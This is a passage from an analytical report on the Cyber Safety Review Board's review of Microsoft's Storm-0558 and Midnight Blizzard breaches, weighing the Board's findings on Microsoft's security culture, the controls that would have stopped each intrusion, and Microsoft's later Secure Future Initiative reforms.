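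The kind of error Microsoft made is better evidence about its governance than the number of errors. The missing check in Exchange Online looks like an ordinary misunderstanding between teams. But Microsoft's management chose to stop replacing consumer keys and kept to that choice for two years, which is more direct evidence about governance. The Board called this a troubling example of decision-making that did not give security enough priority.

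The Board also made the broader claim that Microsoft's culture "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". This is harder to check because the Board published no figures for the company's security spending, no staff survey and no comparison with what Microsoft spent on new features. It inferred low investment from the work Microsoft had left undone.

Rob Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, defended the finding. He is hardly a neutral judge, since he was a member of the Board and the NSA's director of cybersecurity during the review. He named Microsoft's decisions to give enterprise security lower priority as a root cause, but also credited the company with significant efforts to clean up old systems.

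Green claimed more than the Board had. At the hearing, he said the Board had concluded that a strong security culture would have prevented the intrusion, and that the attack was "not sophisticated" by any measure, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. The Board had tied prevention to particular errors and controls. Microsoft's mistakes were avoidable, but combining them took a capable attacker. The Board reported that the FBI and CISA considered the group highly sophisticated, particularly in its knowledge of identity systems.

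### Was the danger obvious only afterwards?

Once investigators know which key the hackers stole, it is easy to see that Microsoft should have retired it. A company of Microsoft's size has many old components, and its managers can't treat every one as an emergency.

But Microsoft had warning of the two most important errors before the attack. It had already planned to retire the key, and a public standard already required the check that Exchange Online lacked. The Board also argued that Operation Aurora and the RSA theft had shown the industry that hackers were after login secrets. That argument holds even if Storm-0558 had nothing to do with those attacks, because a company can learn from an attack without knowing who carried it out.

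The argument that the Board judged Microsoft with hindsight is stronger in the case of the laptop. Microsoft says it chose its checks on acquired companies according to risk, and a networking engineer's device was not an obvious route to the keys for personal email accounts.

### How good is the comparison with rivals?

The Board wrote that all other major cloud providers had worked to address the threat to identity systems. The evidence it cites comes largely from briefings by Google, Amazon and Oracle about their own systems, and the Board does not report testing what they said. These companies had an interest in looking better than Microsoft, with which they share a multibillion-dollar Pentagon cloud contract.

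The Board also compiled its list of good practices from all the providers together. It says that at least one major provider uses each practice, which shows that every practice is feasible, but not that any single rival used them all. Microsoft could therefore fall short of the combined list without being far behind every competitor.

Even so, the comparison is probably broadly accurate. Smith could have disputed it, but instead he told Congress that Microsoft was adopting several of the listed practices, including automatic key rotation and hardware security modules.

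A bigger limitation is that the Board never examined another cloud provider's internal decisions as closely as Microsoft's. If it had spent seven months on a serious breach at Amazon or Google, it might have found postponed repairs and confused teams there too. The Board can still call Microsoft's culture inadequate, because it measured the company against the importance of its products. But the report doesn't prove that customers would be safer with a rival.

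### The interests of the Board's members

At the hearing, Smith said it was "probably a mistake" to appoint people who work for competitors of the company under review. He also said that about two-thirds of the people sitting behind him were trying to sell Congress a "plan B", meaning an alternative to Microsoft.

The Board's members from Microsoft's competitors did not judge this case. Three private-sector members recused themselves, including Heather Adkins, a Google executive and the Board's usual vice chair, according to ProPublica. The Department of Homeland Security says members must step aside if a review examines their employer's or a competitor's products, or if they have a financial interest in the matter. Silvers called the vetting "rigorous".

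None of the four remaining private members worked for a rival cloud provider. Alperovitch had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft and gave evidence to the Board, but he left it before the Board existed. Smith's complaint is therefore stronger against the witnesses than against the members. It also reasonably applies to future reviews, since a company may withhold information if it thinks a competitor will see its answers.

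Senator Ron Wyden instead questioned whether a panel with a majority of federal members could hold government agencies responsible for their own part in a cyberattack. In this review, CISA, the FBI and the NSA had members on the Board and also gave evidence to it. All seven grounds for the Board's finding concern Microsoft, as one would expect in a finding about its culture. Elsewhere in the report, the Board did criticise the government, saying that federal security requirements did not consistently demand sound handling of keys and tokens. That failing meant Microsoft could satisfy its largest customer's rules while leaving an old key in use. It doesn't excuse the company, which understood the risks of its own keys far better than the people who wrote the rules.

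### The second breach as evidence

The Board said the Midnight Blizzard intrusion was outside the scope of its review. It cited only Microsoft's public posts about what the hackers had accessed, but was "troubled" that the intrusion came months after the Storm-0558 breach.

The timing is less damning than this suggests. Microsoft announced its security reform programme, the Secure Future Initiative, on 2 November 2023, and the Russian hackers started guessing passwords later that month. No company could have found and secured every forgotten test account in a few weeks. But Microsoft had known since June that a foreign intelligence service had exploited a weakness in an old part of its sign-in systems, so it had about five months to look for other weaknesses.

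Tom Uren (2024), in *CSRB Lashes Microsoft's 'Cascade of Security Failures' + Supply Chain Compromises*, sided with the Board on this, arguing that once Microsoft had shut Storm-0558 out, it went "back to business as usual" without re-examining the security of its whole cloud. Smith says the November programme grew out of work that began in the summer, straight after the breach. If so, Uren's description is too harsh, but the work evidently hadn't covered the test account by the time the Russians compromised it.

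The best reason to count the second breach is that it resembles the first. Microsoft had left an old signing key in place in one case and an old test application in the other, and both still gave access to important systems. Two examples are not many, but they came from different parts of the company. Smith also accepted in his testimony that stronger steps would have prevented both attacks, so the lack of a formal investigation matters less.

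### An earlier warning about forged tokens

On the morning of Smith's testimony, Thompson read a ProPublica investigation containing evidence the Board did not have. In it, Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft security specialist, said he had spent several years trying to get the company to deal with a weakness in its identity software.

The weakness was in Active Directory Federation Services, a program that customers ran on their own servers to let staff sign in once and use many services. The server held a private key for signing tokens. An intruder who broke into the server could copy the key, forge tokens in any employee's name, and enter the organisation's cloud accounts. Storm-0558 later forged tokens in much the same way with Microsoft's own key.

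Harris proposed telling customers to turn off the single sign-on feature until Microsoft had a permanent fix. He said that a product manager, Mark Morowczynski, agreed that the problem was serious but gave several reasons for refusing:

- A public warning would alert hackers to the weakness.
- Federal employees sign in with smart cards, and the change would stop them from using the cards to reach cloud services.
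- Upsetting the government could cost Microsoft a huge Pentagon contract.
- Microsoft would lose an advantage over Okta, a rival whose users had to sign in twice.

Harris recalled Morowczynski calling it "a business decision, not a technical one". Microsoft's security response team also declined to act, reasoning that an attacker would first have to break into the customer's server. The security company CyberArk published the technique in 2017 under the name Golden SAML, and Russian hackers used it in the SolarWinds campaign. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the feature, as Harris had suggested three years earlier.

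Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It said that its assessment had gone through multiple reviews and was "aligned with the industry consensus". A CyberArk researcher gave this some support, recalling that colleagues at other companies had also asked what the big deal was. Smith had told the Senate in 2021 that the hackers used the technique in only 15 per cent, or nine, of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by then. But he had also assured Congress that the SolarWinds hackers exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product, which is true only if one accepts the company's view that a way to forge its customers' tokens was not a vulnerability.

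Harris now works for CrowdStrike, and he is the only source for what Morowczynski told him. Three former colleagues, whom ProPublica did not name, remembered him complaining about the decision at the time. Other former employees described the incentives at Microsoft. Nate Warfield, who spent four years on the security response team, said that staff in the cloud business were promoted for releasing "the next new shiny thing" rather than for fixing security bugs.

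The accounts of Harris and his former colleagues make the Board's conclusion about culture more believable. The Board could show what Microsoft had failed to do, but it had little evidence of why. The accounts offer a reason, and they don't depend on the Board's seven grounds. However, they describe events before 2021, and some teams may have changed since.

### The SolarWinds review that never happened

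The executive order that created the Board required it to start with SolarWinds, but the Board never reviewed that breach. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas and CISA's director, Jen Easterly, instead told it to review a newly discovered flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. Its next two reviews did not cover SolarWinds either.

When the Board had published only one report, the security executive Tarah Wheeler argued in *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents* that it should examine major past incidents so that patterns would emerge. Her point applies to the verdict on Microsoft's culture, because a culture becomes visible over many decisions and the Board had thoroughly investigated only one Microsoft breach.

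Silvers told ProPublica that others had already "closely studied" SolarWinds and that the department wanted the Board to take cases where there was more left to learn. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, first found that the Board had not carried out the president's order. It later accepted the Log4j report and an unpublished National Security Council review as substitutes, although it had not seen the latter. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, replied that a secret report can't give the security community a detailed public account of an attack.

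Wyden said that real oversight might have prevented the 2023 breach. The department disagreed, saying the two incidents were quite different and that a SolarWinds review would not necessarily have uncovered the same gaps. The department is probably right about the details, because the SolarWinds hackers took keys from customers' servers and the flaw in Exchange Online did not exist until 2022. But a review that dealt seriously with forged tokens might have led someone to ask how Microsoft managed its own signing keys, and in 2021 the company had just stopped replacing some of them.

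Either way, the missing review counts against the idea that the department was using the Board to attack Microsoft, because the department passed up a case that ProPublica thought would have been "devastating" to the company.

### Putting security before new features

The Board's first three recommendations deal with culture. In the first, the Board asks Microsoft's chief executive and directors to focus on culture personally, publish a plan for security reforms with specific timelines, and hold leaders at every level accountable for carrying it out. In the third, it asks all cloud providers to take responsibility for their customers' security, and their senior leaders to make security a business priority and create internal incentives for it.

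Recommendation 2 would cost Microsoft the most. The Board says the company's leaders "should consider" telling teams to give lower priority to new cloud and product features until security has improved substantially. Bajak reported this as a call to put new features on hold, but the Board's wording is softer. The Board wanted Microsoft to assess and deal with every feature's security risks before release.

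Microsoft founder Bill Gates had given the same advice in 2002, when he told all employees that if a new feature competed with a security fix, "we need to choose security". The Board concluded that the company had drifted away from this principle. After the report, chief executive Satya Nadella wrote to employees that if they faced a trade-off between security and another priority, they should "Do security". According to Smith, Nadella considered security more important even than the company's work on artificial intelligence.

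Nadella's memo said security would come before new features "in some cases", which leaves managers to decide each time. Former employees told ProPublica that Gates's memo had worked at first and then lost its force, so another memo may not be enough. Changes to pay may last longer. The day before the hearing, Microsoft's directors tied part of senior executives' annual bonuses to security and made security part of every employee's twice-yearly review. That addresses the problem Warfield described, provided managers don't treat the security part of the review as a formality.

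An early test came in May 2024, when Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that regularly takes and stores pictures of the user's screen. Microsoft expanded its security programme the same month. Privacy and security experts objected to Recall, and Microsoft changed it in June. Thompson cited the announcement as a reason for concern, while Smith offered the change as an example of the new approach. Microsoft did act before release, as the Board had asked, but only after people outside the company had pointed out the risks.

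## Which controls would have stopped the two intrusions?

Storm-0558 would have failed if Outlook Web Access had checked each token against a record of the tokens Microsoft had issued. Midnight Blizzard would probably have failed if the test account had required multifactor authentication, or if Microsoft had deleted the old test application. Neither group would have been stopped by the controls that applied to the other. Storm-0558 forged its tokens, while Midnight Blizzard got Microsoft's own identity provider to issue real ones, which a check for forgeries would have accepted.

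The Cyber Safety Review Board dealt with forgery in recommendation 6, where it asks cloud providers to design their sign-in systems so that an attacker can't compromise the whole system at once. It lists eight mechanisms for this and says that each would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the 2023 intrusion. That is roughly right, but some would have stopped the attack at the first forged token, while others would barely have slowed it.

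### Recognising a token that nobody issued

Microsoft's mail service validated tokens by checking only their signature and contents. With stateful tokens, the identity provider records a unique identifier for each token in a database, and the mail service looks up that identifier before opening the mailbox. An attacker with a stolen signing key could still forge a valid signature, but the lookup would fail because he can't add the token to the database.

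Checking each token against a record of the tokens issued is the surest of the eight defences because it works however the attacker got the key. Microsoft's analysts eventually found the forgery by much the same comparison. It matters where the check happens, because Storm-0558 presented its forged token to Outlook Web Access and exchanged it there for a real one. A lookup at Exchange Online alone might have found a valid record for the second token.

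Stateful checks require a database lookup every time a service validates a token, and if that database fails, email can go down too. The Board notes that these checks also can't cover other companies' services that rely on the provider's sign-in system. Those services validate tokens on their own machines, so the outside applications that Wiz worried about would have stayed exposed.

An easier method is to put proprietary data in each token and look for tokens that lack it. Suppose the last four characters of every token's identifier are calculated from the rest with a secret formula. Filling them in at random will set off an alarm. But a forger who studies enough real tokens might work out the formula, and Storm-0558 knew Microsoft's sign-in systems well. The Board therefore treats this method as an early warning and doesn't suggest relying on it.

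Linkable tokens would mainly have helped investigators. All tokens from the same sign-in share an identifier that customers can see in their logs, and a forged token would have had no matching sign-in. This would have given the State Department a clearer signal than an unfamiliar application, and Microsoft could have cancelled all the tokens derived from the forgery at once. The hackers would still have read some mail first, and a customer without logs would have seen nothing.

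### Making a key harder to steal and less useful

Automated rotation limits how long a stolen key works. The Board suggests, for example, replacing keys monthly. If Storm-0558 took the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, monthly rotation would have invalidated it well over a year before the first known forgery. If the group took it in the spring of 2023, rotation would only have shortened the group's access. Rotation would not have helped much if the group could steal each new key.

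Separate keys for each customer would have limited the group's access. A thief with the State Department's key could enter State's mailboxes but not Commerce's. This works only if the mail service checks which customer a key belongs to, and Exchange Online had skipped a very similar check. A provider with millions of customers would also have to create, store, publish and replace millions of keys, which may be why the Board suggests separate customer keys only "in some cases". Personal accounts have no organisation to attach a key to, though a provider could divide those users into groups.

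Isolated storage keeps an intruder from copying the signing key. A hardware security module receives the text of a token, signs it internally and returns the signature. If the 2016 key had existed only in such a module, a crash of the signing program could not have put it in a memory dump, because the program would never have held the key. This would have prevented the key from being stolen in the way Microsoft suspects, and in most other ways. An intruder who controlled the signing system could still have used the module to sign forged tokens, but only while inside Microsoft's network.

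Signing tokens in hardware security modules is difficult at scale. If a provider signs 100,000 tokens a second and each module can sign 5,000, it needs at least 20 modules, plus spares and copies near its users. These figures are illustrative, but the Board accepts that traditional modules may not be viable in some situations. It considers isolating the key and releasing it as little as possible more important than using a particular device.

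Common authentication libraries are harder to judge. A single library would have made Microsoft's repair faster, but it would have prevented the break-in only if it had contained the check that Microsoft's libraries lacked. Without that check, a common library would have put the same flaw in every system that used it.

Bound tokens would have helped least. A bound token contains the fingerprint of a public key, and the user's device signs a fresh proof with the matching private key for each request, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. But Storm-0558 could have put the fingerprint of its own key in a forged token and signed the proofs itself.

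The Board makes a more modest case for binding in this intrusion. Responders spent a lot of time investigating whether tokens had been stolen, and with bound tokens, Britain's NCSC might have given up that theory before it collected the victims' phones. Binding could have mattered more in 2021, when Storm-0558 copied an engineer's token and replayed it on Microsoft's corporate network, but the group had also compromised the engineer's device and might have worked from that instead.

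### What Google, Amazon and Oracle built

Google's design is the closest model for a mail service. After Operation Aurora, Google rebuilt its identity system to use recorded tokens as far as possible, and shortened the validity period of the unrecorded tokens it still uses. It also automated key rotation where it could, and gave staff hardware-backed second factors to protect the identity systems. The repeated "where possible" in the Board's description means that even Google had not eliminated tokens that a thief with the right key could forge.

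Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has programs sign each request instead of presenting a token. In its scheme, called Signature Version 4, each user or role has a secret key. The customer's program never sends that secret and doesn't sign with it directly. It derives a narrower key using HMAC, a calculation that mixes a secret with some text and that nobody can practically run backwards:

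1. Date key = HMAC(secret, date)
2. Region key = HMAC(date key, region)
3. Service key = HMAC(region key, service)
4. Signing key = HMAC(service key, a fixed label)

The program then uses the signing key to calculate a signature from the time and the details of the request, such as the file to be read. Amazon repeats the calculation and compares the results.

If a thief copies the official's signed request to read a file called "budget", he can't change it to "payroll", because the signature would no longer match. He can resend the original request and get the same file, but only for a few minutes, until its timestamp is too old. A thief who obtains the derived signing key can do more, but only with one service, in one region, on one day. This is what the Board means when it says that these credentials are not susceptible to token replay.

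Anyone who copies the long-term secret from a customer's laptop can still sign any request that user may make until the customer revokes it. Amazon must also protect the secrets, or keys derived from them, because it needs them to repeat the signing calculation. AWS (2024) said in response to the Board's report that it was "not affected by the issues described". The design supports that claim for Storm-0558's method, though the claim is Amazon's assessment of its own service.

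Oracle requires each customer tenancy to have its own key pair. The private key signs every request sent over an encrypted connection, and the public key verifies the signature. A thief who breaches a provider that stores only public keys can't use them to sign requests, and a stolen private key endangers only the tenancy it belongs to.

Amazon's and Oracle's schemes suit programs, which can easily hold a key and sign every request. They are harder to apply to people who read their mail in any available browser, and Storm-0558 got in through webmail.

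### Why Microsoft stopped replacing its keys

Rotation is the simplest of the eight mechanisms, but Microsoft stopped it after the 2021 outage. Replacing a key requires careful timing because services store copies of the public key list instead of fetching it for every request. Suppose the slowest service refreshes its copy once a day and tokens last up to 90 minutes. Staff have to publish the new key, wait a day, start signing with it, wait another 90 minutes, then remove the old one. If they switch too early, services that don't yet recognise the new key reject valid tokens. With one key for all personal accounts, a mistake can affect all of them at once.

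Availability and security do conflict, but less than Microsoft's decision implies. In this example, replacing the key safely leaves the old one in place for about a day longer, which hardly matters if the provider replaces keys every month. Rotation was dangerous mainly because staff did it rarely and by hand. Automating it would have reduced both the risk of an outage and the risk from a stolen key. A pause of a few months to build the automation would have been defensible, but Microsoft's pause lasted until the break-in.

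Microsoft replaced the stolen key and revoked all its other valid consumer keys within about three days of discovering the forgery. The Board mentions no resulting outage. That suggests Microsoft could have rotated the keys earlier if it had treated the job as urgent, although a company under attack will accept risks it would otherwise avoid.

Stateful tokens create the same conflict in another form. If the database of issued tokens fails, the provider has to either lock everyone out or accept tokens it can't check. Accepting them keeps the mail running but gives a forger a reason to make the database fail.

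### What would have stopped Midnight Blizzard

Multifactor authentication on the test account would have made the guessed password useless. It is weaker against Midnight Blizzard's newer methods, such as device-code attacks. In these, a hacker starts signing in on his own machine, receives a short code, and persuades the victim to enter it on Microsoft's real sign-in page. The victim completes the second check, and the hacker's machine receives the tokens. Microsoft (2025) described such a campaign by a group it called Storm-2372, which it identified in July 2026 as a sub-cluster of Midnight Blizzard. In its report on the hotel sign-in portals, Microsoft (2026) says that hackers it calls Storm-2945 have used similar tricks since February 2026 to register devices in Entra ID and collect data from Microsoft 365.

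These attacks depend on deceiving a person, and probably nobody was reading messages sent to the forgotten test account. Multifactor authentication would therefore have protected that account better than it protects a diplomat's account.

Removing the old application would have worked even if the hackers had got into the account. Removal is technically trivial, but somebody first has to find the application and confirm that nothing depends on it. Microsoft advises customers to closely review privileges that belong to unknown or unused identities, or that don't fit the application's purpose. An administrator who is unsure can disable an application for a month before deleting it, so that a mistake is easy to reverse.

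Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. An audit of those permissions needs to cover more than the one role the hackers used in 2023, since Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard has used two others to read mail in past attacks. One of them, ApplicationImpersonation, lets a program do anything in a mailbox that the mailbox's owner could do. Companies grant it for ordinary reasons, such as connecting a video-conferencing system to staff calendars.

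In a 2026 case, least privilege stopped hackers from securing lasting access but didn't prevent them from stealing data. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2949 took over user accounts and tried to add its own credentials to an application, so that it could return after the users recovered their accounts (Microsoft, 2026). The attempt failed because the hackers lacked the necessary permissions. They then tricked their way into three more accounts and took files from the victims' cloud storage.

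Separating test from production would have removed the link that made the test account valuable. *Reflecting on the 2024 Microsoft Breach* (Theimer, 2025), written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends the same security rules in test environments as everywhere else. It also recommends no standing privileges, which means people receive elevated rights for a set period and then lose them. If the test application's rights had expired, the hackers would have taken over a program that could do very little. Expiring rights suit people better than programs, though. A nightly backup needs its rights every night, and if they lapse by accident, the company may not find out until it needs the backup.

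Alerts would have come too late to keep the hackers out, but probably early enough to limit the damage. Besides the rule for new mailbox permissions, Microsoft lists alerts for a program that requests much more mail within days of receiving new credentials, and for a program that reads mail after being created by a suspicious user. Midnight Blizzard did several of the things these alerts look for in Microsoft's own systems and stayed for up to seven weeks.

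### The two cases side by side

The table judges each control on its own, as if everything else had stayed the same.

| Control | Storm-0558 | Midnight Blizzard |
|---|---|---|
| Stateful tokens | Prevented, if Outlook Web Access did the check | No help, since the tokens were real |
| Automated key rotation | Prevented if the theft was in 2021, otherwise shortened | No help |
| Keys per customer | Narrowed, if the mail service checked the key's owner | No help |
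| Bound tokens | Little help with the forgery | No help |
| Common libraries | Faster repair; prevented access to work mail only if the code had the missing check | No help |
| Isolated key storage | Probably prevented the theft of the key | No help |
| Linkable tokens | Revealed, and made the clean-up easier | Little help, since the programs signed in for themselves |
| Proprietary data in tokens | Probably revealed | No help |
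| Multifactor authentication everywhere | No help | Prevented |
| Inventory and removal of what is old | Prevented, by retiring the 2016 key | Prevented, by deleting the test application |
| Least privilege for applications | No help | Prevented or narrowed |
| Separation of test from production | No help with the forgery | Prevented |
| Alerts on new mailbox permissions | No help, since the group needed none | Revealed sooner |
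| Alerts on unusual programs reading mail | Revealed, as at State | Revealed sooner |

Only two controls would have helped substantially in both cases: removing old keys and applications, and monitoring which programs read mail. A provider could adopt all eight of the Board's mechanisms and still lose its executives' email the way Microsoft did to Midnight Blizzard. The Board wrote recommendation 6 about forged tokens, so this gap isn't a fault in it, but customers shouldn't treat the list as a complete test of a provider's security. The table also doesn't rank the controls in general. Multifactor authentication, for example, would not have stopped Storm-0558, but it does stop many ordinary attacks.

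### The standards in 2026

In recommendation 11, the Board asks providers to adopt two standards it calls emerging. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) is a common method for binding tokens. Shared Signals lets companies warn each other about risky sessions. For example, if an agency's identity provider learns that an official's laptop is infected, it can alert the other services she uses, and they can end her sessions before her tokens expire.

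The Internet Engineering Task Force published the DPoP standard in September 2023, and the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards, approved the final Shared Signals specifications in September 2025. The foundation's FAPI 2.0 security profile, designed for banking and other high-risk services, requires bound tokens, using either DPoP or an older certificate-based method. Bearer tokens remain common elsewhere, partly because binding works only after both the program and the service change. There seems to be no reliable public data on how widely either standard is used.

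Wider use of token binding would reduce token theft, a common attack, but it would not have stopped either intrusion. Midnight Blizzard's programs could have registered their own keys. A device-code attack also gets around binding, because the hacker's machine requests the token and the identity provider binds it to that machine.

The Board seems to have recognized that finishing these standards would not be enough. In recommendation 12, it asks standards bodies to revise them to account for state hackers who attack a provider's core identity system. In recommendation 13, it calls for requirements or guidance on key rotation, recorded credentials, linked credentials and key scope. These would have done more against Storm-0558 than DPoP, which does not prevent a provider from signing tokens with a seven-year-old key.

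### Storm-0940 and the application route

Attackers can still get into Microsoft 365 through application credentials. The best recent evidence is Microsoft's October 2026 report on Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft (2024) had described the group using passwords that other hackers had guessed through a network of hijacked home and office routers.

*Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group's password guessing failed this time. Over four days up to 14 October, the group made more than 151,000 attempts on 327 accounts at eight organisations, or about 460 per account, and none succeeded. The next day it turned to ConnectWise, whose Cloud Backup service has access to its customers' Microsoft 365 data.

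EconoTimes' *Microsoft Ties Storm-0940 to Compromised ConnectWise Application Credentials* (2026) reports that the group used stolen credentials for the backup application to attempt sign-ins at more than 2,250 tenants. It automated the work with ARTEX, an open-source tool in which AI agents carry out a break-in with little human help. Microsoft put the peak rate at 2,900 attempts a minute. In some tenants, the agents then changed application credentials, user groups and privileged roles. Microsoft did not say how many customers the group compromised, and it cautioned that a successful sign-in doesn't prove that the hackers took data.

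Like Midnight Blizzard, Storm-0940 used a trusted application with broad rights and then tried to give itself lasting access. But Storm-0940 went through a supplier, so a customer could have been exposed even with multifactor authentication for all its staff and no forgotten test accounts.

Least privilege would have helped those customers only partly, because a backup service has to read nearly everything it backs up. It is much less clear that the service needs the power to change who holds privileged roles, and Kapko quotes Microsoft's warning that such an application can provide access "beyond its originally intended purpose". In June 2026, Microsoft began turning on a lock for new applications that protects their sensitive settings from changes made outside the tenant where the developer registered them. Existing applications, including the old, neglected ones that caused the problems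 in 2023, don't get the lock automatically.

Another group, Storm-3168, has used the same route as Storm-0940. According to Microsoft's *Threat intelligence* page, it used AI agents and compromised application identities to explore customers' cloud systems and delete resources. Igor Tsyganskiy, a Microsoft executive, called the ConnectWise attack "one of many" in a wave that began in early October.

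ConnectWise shut down services on 17 October and began restoring them in phases four days later, while advising customers to keep their connections disabled. Disconnecting the backup service stops the hackers from using its credentials but doesn't remove any credentials they added to other applications. Customers have to search for those themselves, much as federal agencies had to after Midnight Blizzard, and they have less time when the intruder can try thousands of tenants in a minute.

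## Has Microsoft fixed the weaknesses the breaches exposed?

Microsoft has probably fixed the specific weaknesses that let Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard in. It now keeps its signing keys in protected hardware and replaces them automatically, and it has deleted millions of unused tenants and more than a million unused applications. Almost all the evidence for this comes from Microsoft. Outsiders have also kept finding related faults in older parts of its products, including one in 2025 that could have given an attacker control of almost any customer's tenant.

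### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft launched the Secure Future Initiative on 2 November 2023 to use AI for cyber defence, build software more securely, and press for stronger international rules against state hacking. It directly addressed Storm-0558 by promising to build an automated system that would keep signing keys out of reach even if an attacker compromised the programs using them. Microsoft also promised to halve the time it took to fix vulnerabilities in its cloud.

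Microsoft expanded the programme on 3 May 2024, a month after the Cyber Safety Review Board's report came out. Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) set out three principles: security by design, security by default and secure operations. "By default" meant that protections would be on from the start, take no extra effort and not be optional, which would have ruled out a test account without multifactor authentication. Microsoft divided the work into six areas, which it calls pillars:

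- identities and secrets
- tenants and production systems
- networks
- the systems that engineers use to build software
- detecting threats
- responding to them

By April 2025, Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the programme for 11 months, and in November it put the figure at 35,000. Either number equals roughly 15 per cent of its 2024 workforce. These are full-time equivalents, so they may include the time of people who spend only part of their week on security.

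Microsoft calls its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, a September 2024 article on the technology site Thurrott, rejected that claim because Microsoft had not halted development of its main products, as it had for Bill Gates's security drive in 2002. The article still judged the company sincere about improving. The comparison with 2002 is useful because the Board had suggested that Microsoft give new features lower priority. But a company with Microsoft's staff can do a lot of security work without stopping feature development.

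Microsoft also changed who answers for security by appointing deputy chief information security officers for its main businesses and putting them on a governance council. Senior executives review the programme every week, and the directors get an update every quarter. By April 2025, all 14 deputies had listed and ranked the risks in their areas. Microsoft later gave the council three more functions, including one for suppliers and other third parties. This structure could help with a problem like the 2016 key, where the staff responsible knew about the risk but nobody senior enough made them deal with it.

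Microsoft has linked executives' pay to security, but only modestly. Smith told Congress that, from July 2024, a third of the individual performance part of each senior executive's annual bonus would depend on cybersecurity. Chief executive Satya Nadella also asked the directors to reduce his cash bonus for the year that had just ended. He received $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have got, according to Microsoft's 2024 proxy statement. His total pay still rose 63 per cent to $79.1 million, mostly in shares. An executive paid mainly in shares gains more from whatever raises the share price, and new AI products may do that faster than better key management.

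### What Microsoft says it has changed

Microsoft published progress reports in September 2024, April 2025, November 2025 and July 2026. The table gives its figures for the weaknesses involved in the two breaches.

| What Microsoft measures | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signing keys in hardware security modules, with automatic rotation | Complete for both identity systems in its public and US government clouds, September 2024 | Also moved about 95% of Entra ID's signing machines to confidential computing, November 2025 |
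| Entra ID tokens checked by the standard library in Microsoft's own applications | 90%, April 2025 | More than 94%, November 2025 |
| Phishing-resistant multifactor authentication | 92% of employees' productivity accounts, April 2025 | 99.97% of user and device pairs, July 2026 |
| Unused tenants removed | 6.3 million, April 2025 | A further 560,000, November 2025 |
| Unused applications removed | 730,000, September 2024 | 1.4 million, July 2026 |
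| Credentials that no longer work across security boundaries | About 94%, April 2025 | 98.7%, July 2026 |
| Security logs | Teams adopting a two-year minimum, April 2025 | More than 72% of services fully follow the standard log format, November 2025 |

The change most relevant to Storm-0558 is in how Microsoft handles its signing keys. It now uses hardware security modules to generate, store and rotate them, according to TechTarget. That doesn't necessarily mean the modules also sign every token, which is hard at Microsoft's scale, so the signing service may still handle key material in memory. This would explain why Microsoft has also moved the service for personal accounts, and most of the one for organisations, to confidential virtual machines, which encrypt their memory while programs run. An ordinary crash dump from such a machine should be much less useful to a thief.

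Automatic key rotation removes the weakness that the Board criticised most. Its value depends on how often Microsoft replaces the keys, which the company's progress summaries don't specify.

The figure for the standard library is harder to interpret because it counts tokens, so a few very busy services can account for most of it. If Microsoft had 100 services and ten of them handled 94 per cent of the tokens, for example, it could reach 94 per cent by fixing only those ten. Old and rarely used services are likely to be among the last to change, and they are also where an attacker would hope to find a missing check. Even full coverage helps only if the library now performs every check, which the one the mail team relied on in 2023 did not.

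Microsoft also reports progress on two other defences the Board recommended, but gives no figures. It says it has "high coverage for critical tokens" in stateful validation, the token lookup that would have exposed Storm-0558's forgeries, and has divided up "many key types" so that each key gives access to less. Customers can't tell from this whether Outlook Web Access now looks up each token before opening a mailbox.

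The figure for multifactor authentication looks close to perfect, but it may not cover the kind of account the Midnight Blizzard hackers used. An old test account might belong to no employee and have no registered device, so a count of employees or of user and device pairs could miss it. Microsoft has taken other steps that would catch such an account. It made multifactor authentication mandatory for all users of Azure, its cloud computing service, and set up a separate group of tenants with strict controls for testing and demonstrations. It also automatically registers every new tenant in its security emergency system, so the security team at least knows the tenant exists.

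Removing old tenants and applications addresses the problem more directly. Midnight Blizzard entered the corporate tenant through a test application of the kind Microsoft has been deleting. It has also been removing credentials that let an intruder cross from one tenant or environment to another. Microsoft doesn't give the total, so the remaining 1.3 per cent could still be a large number, and Midnight Blizzard needed only one such route.

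Logging has improved more slowly. In November 2025, more than a quarter of Microsoft's services did not fully follow the company's standard log format, and one of seven major log categories did not meet the minimum retention period. If someone stole a key through one of those services, Microsoft might again be unable to work out how.

Microsoft still has a lot to do, by its own measure. In April 2025, it rated five of the programme's 28 objectives as nearly complete and 11 as having made significant progress. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their target, three that are nearly complete and 12 with significant progress. If the total is still 28, ten had still not made significant progress more than two years after Microsoft expanded the programme.

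### Who checks the figures?

Microsoft chooses what to measure, measures it and publishes the results. There seems to be no public audit by an outside firm. In November 2025, Microsoft began mapping its progress to a cybersecurity framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This makes the programme easier to compare with other companies' but doesn't verify Microsoft's numbers.

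Outsiders can check one of the claims by saving copies of Microsoft's public key lists, as Wiz did in 2023, and seeing how long each key stays on them. The lists would show if Microsoft had left another key in place for seven years, but not where it kept the matching private key or who had access to it.

Outside researchers also test Microsoft's products directly. In early 2025, they found 180 new vulnerabilities in its cloud and AI products during Zero Day Quest, a hacking event run by Microsoft. This is better evidence than a percentage, because the researchers had a reason to find weaknesses. It also supports Microsoft's claim to have become more open to outside criticism. But Microsoft can't tell from such an event how many flaws the researchers missed, and a few months later one researcher working alone found a much more serious one.

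### Another missing check in the sign-in system

In July 2025, the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID (CVE-2025-55241) that could have made him an administrator of almost any organisation's tenant. He described it that September in a blog post, *One Token to rule them all*.

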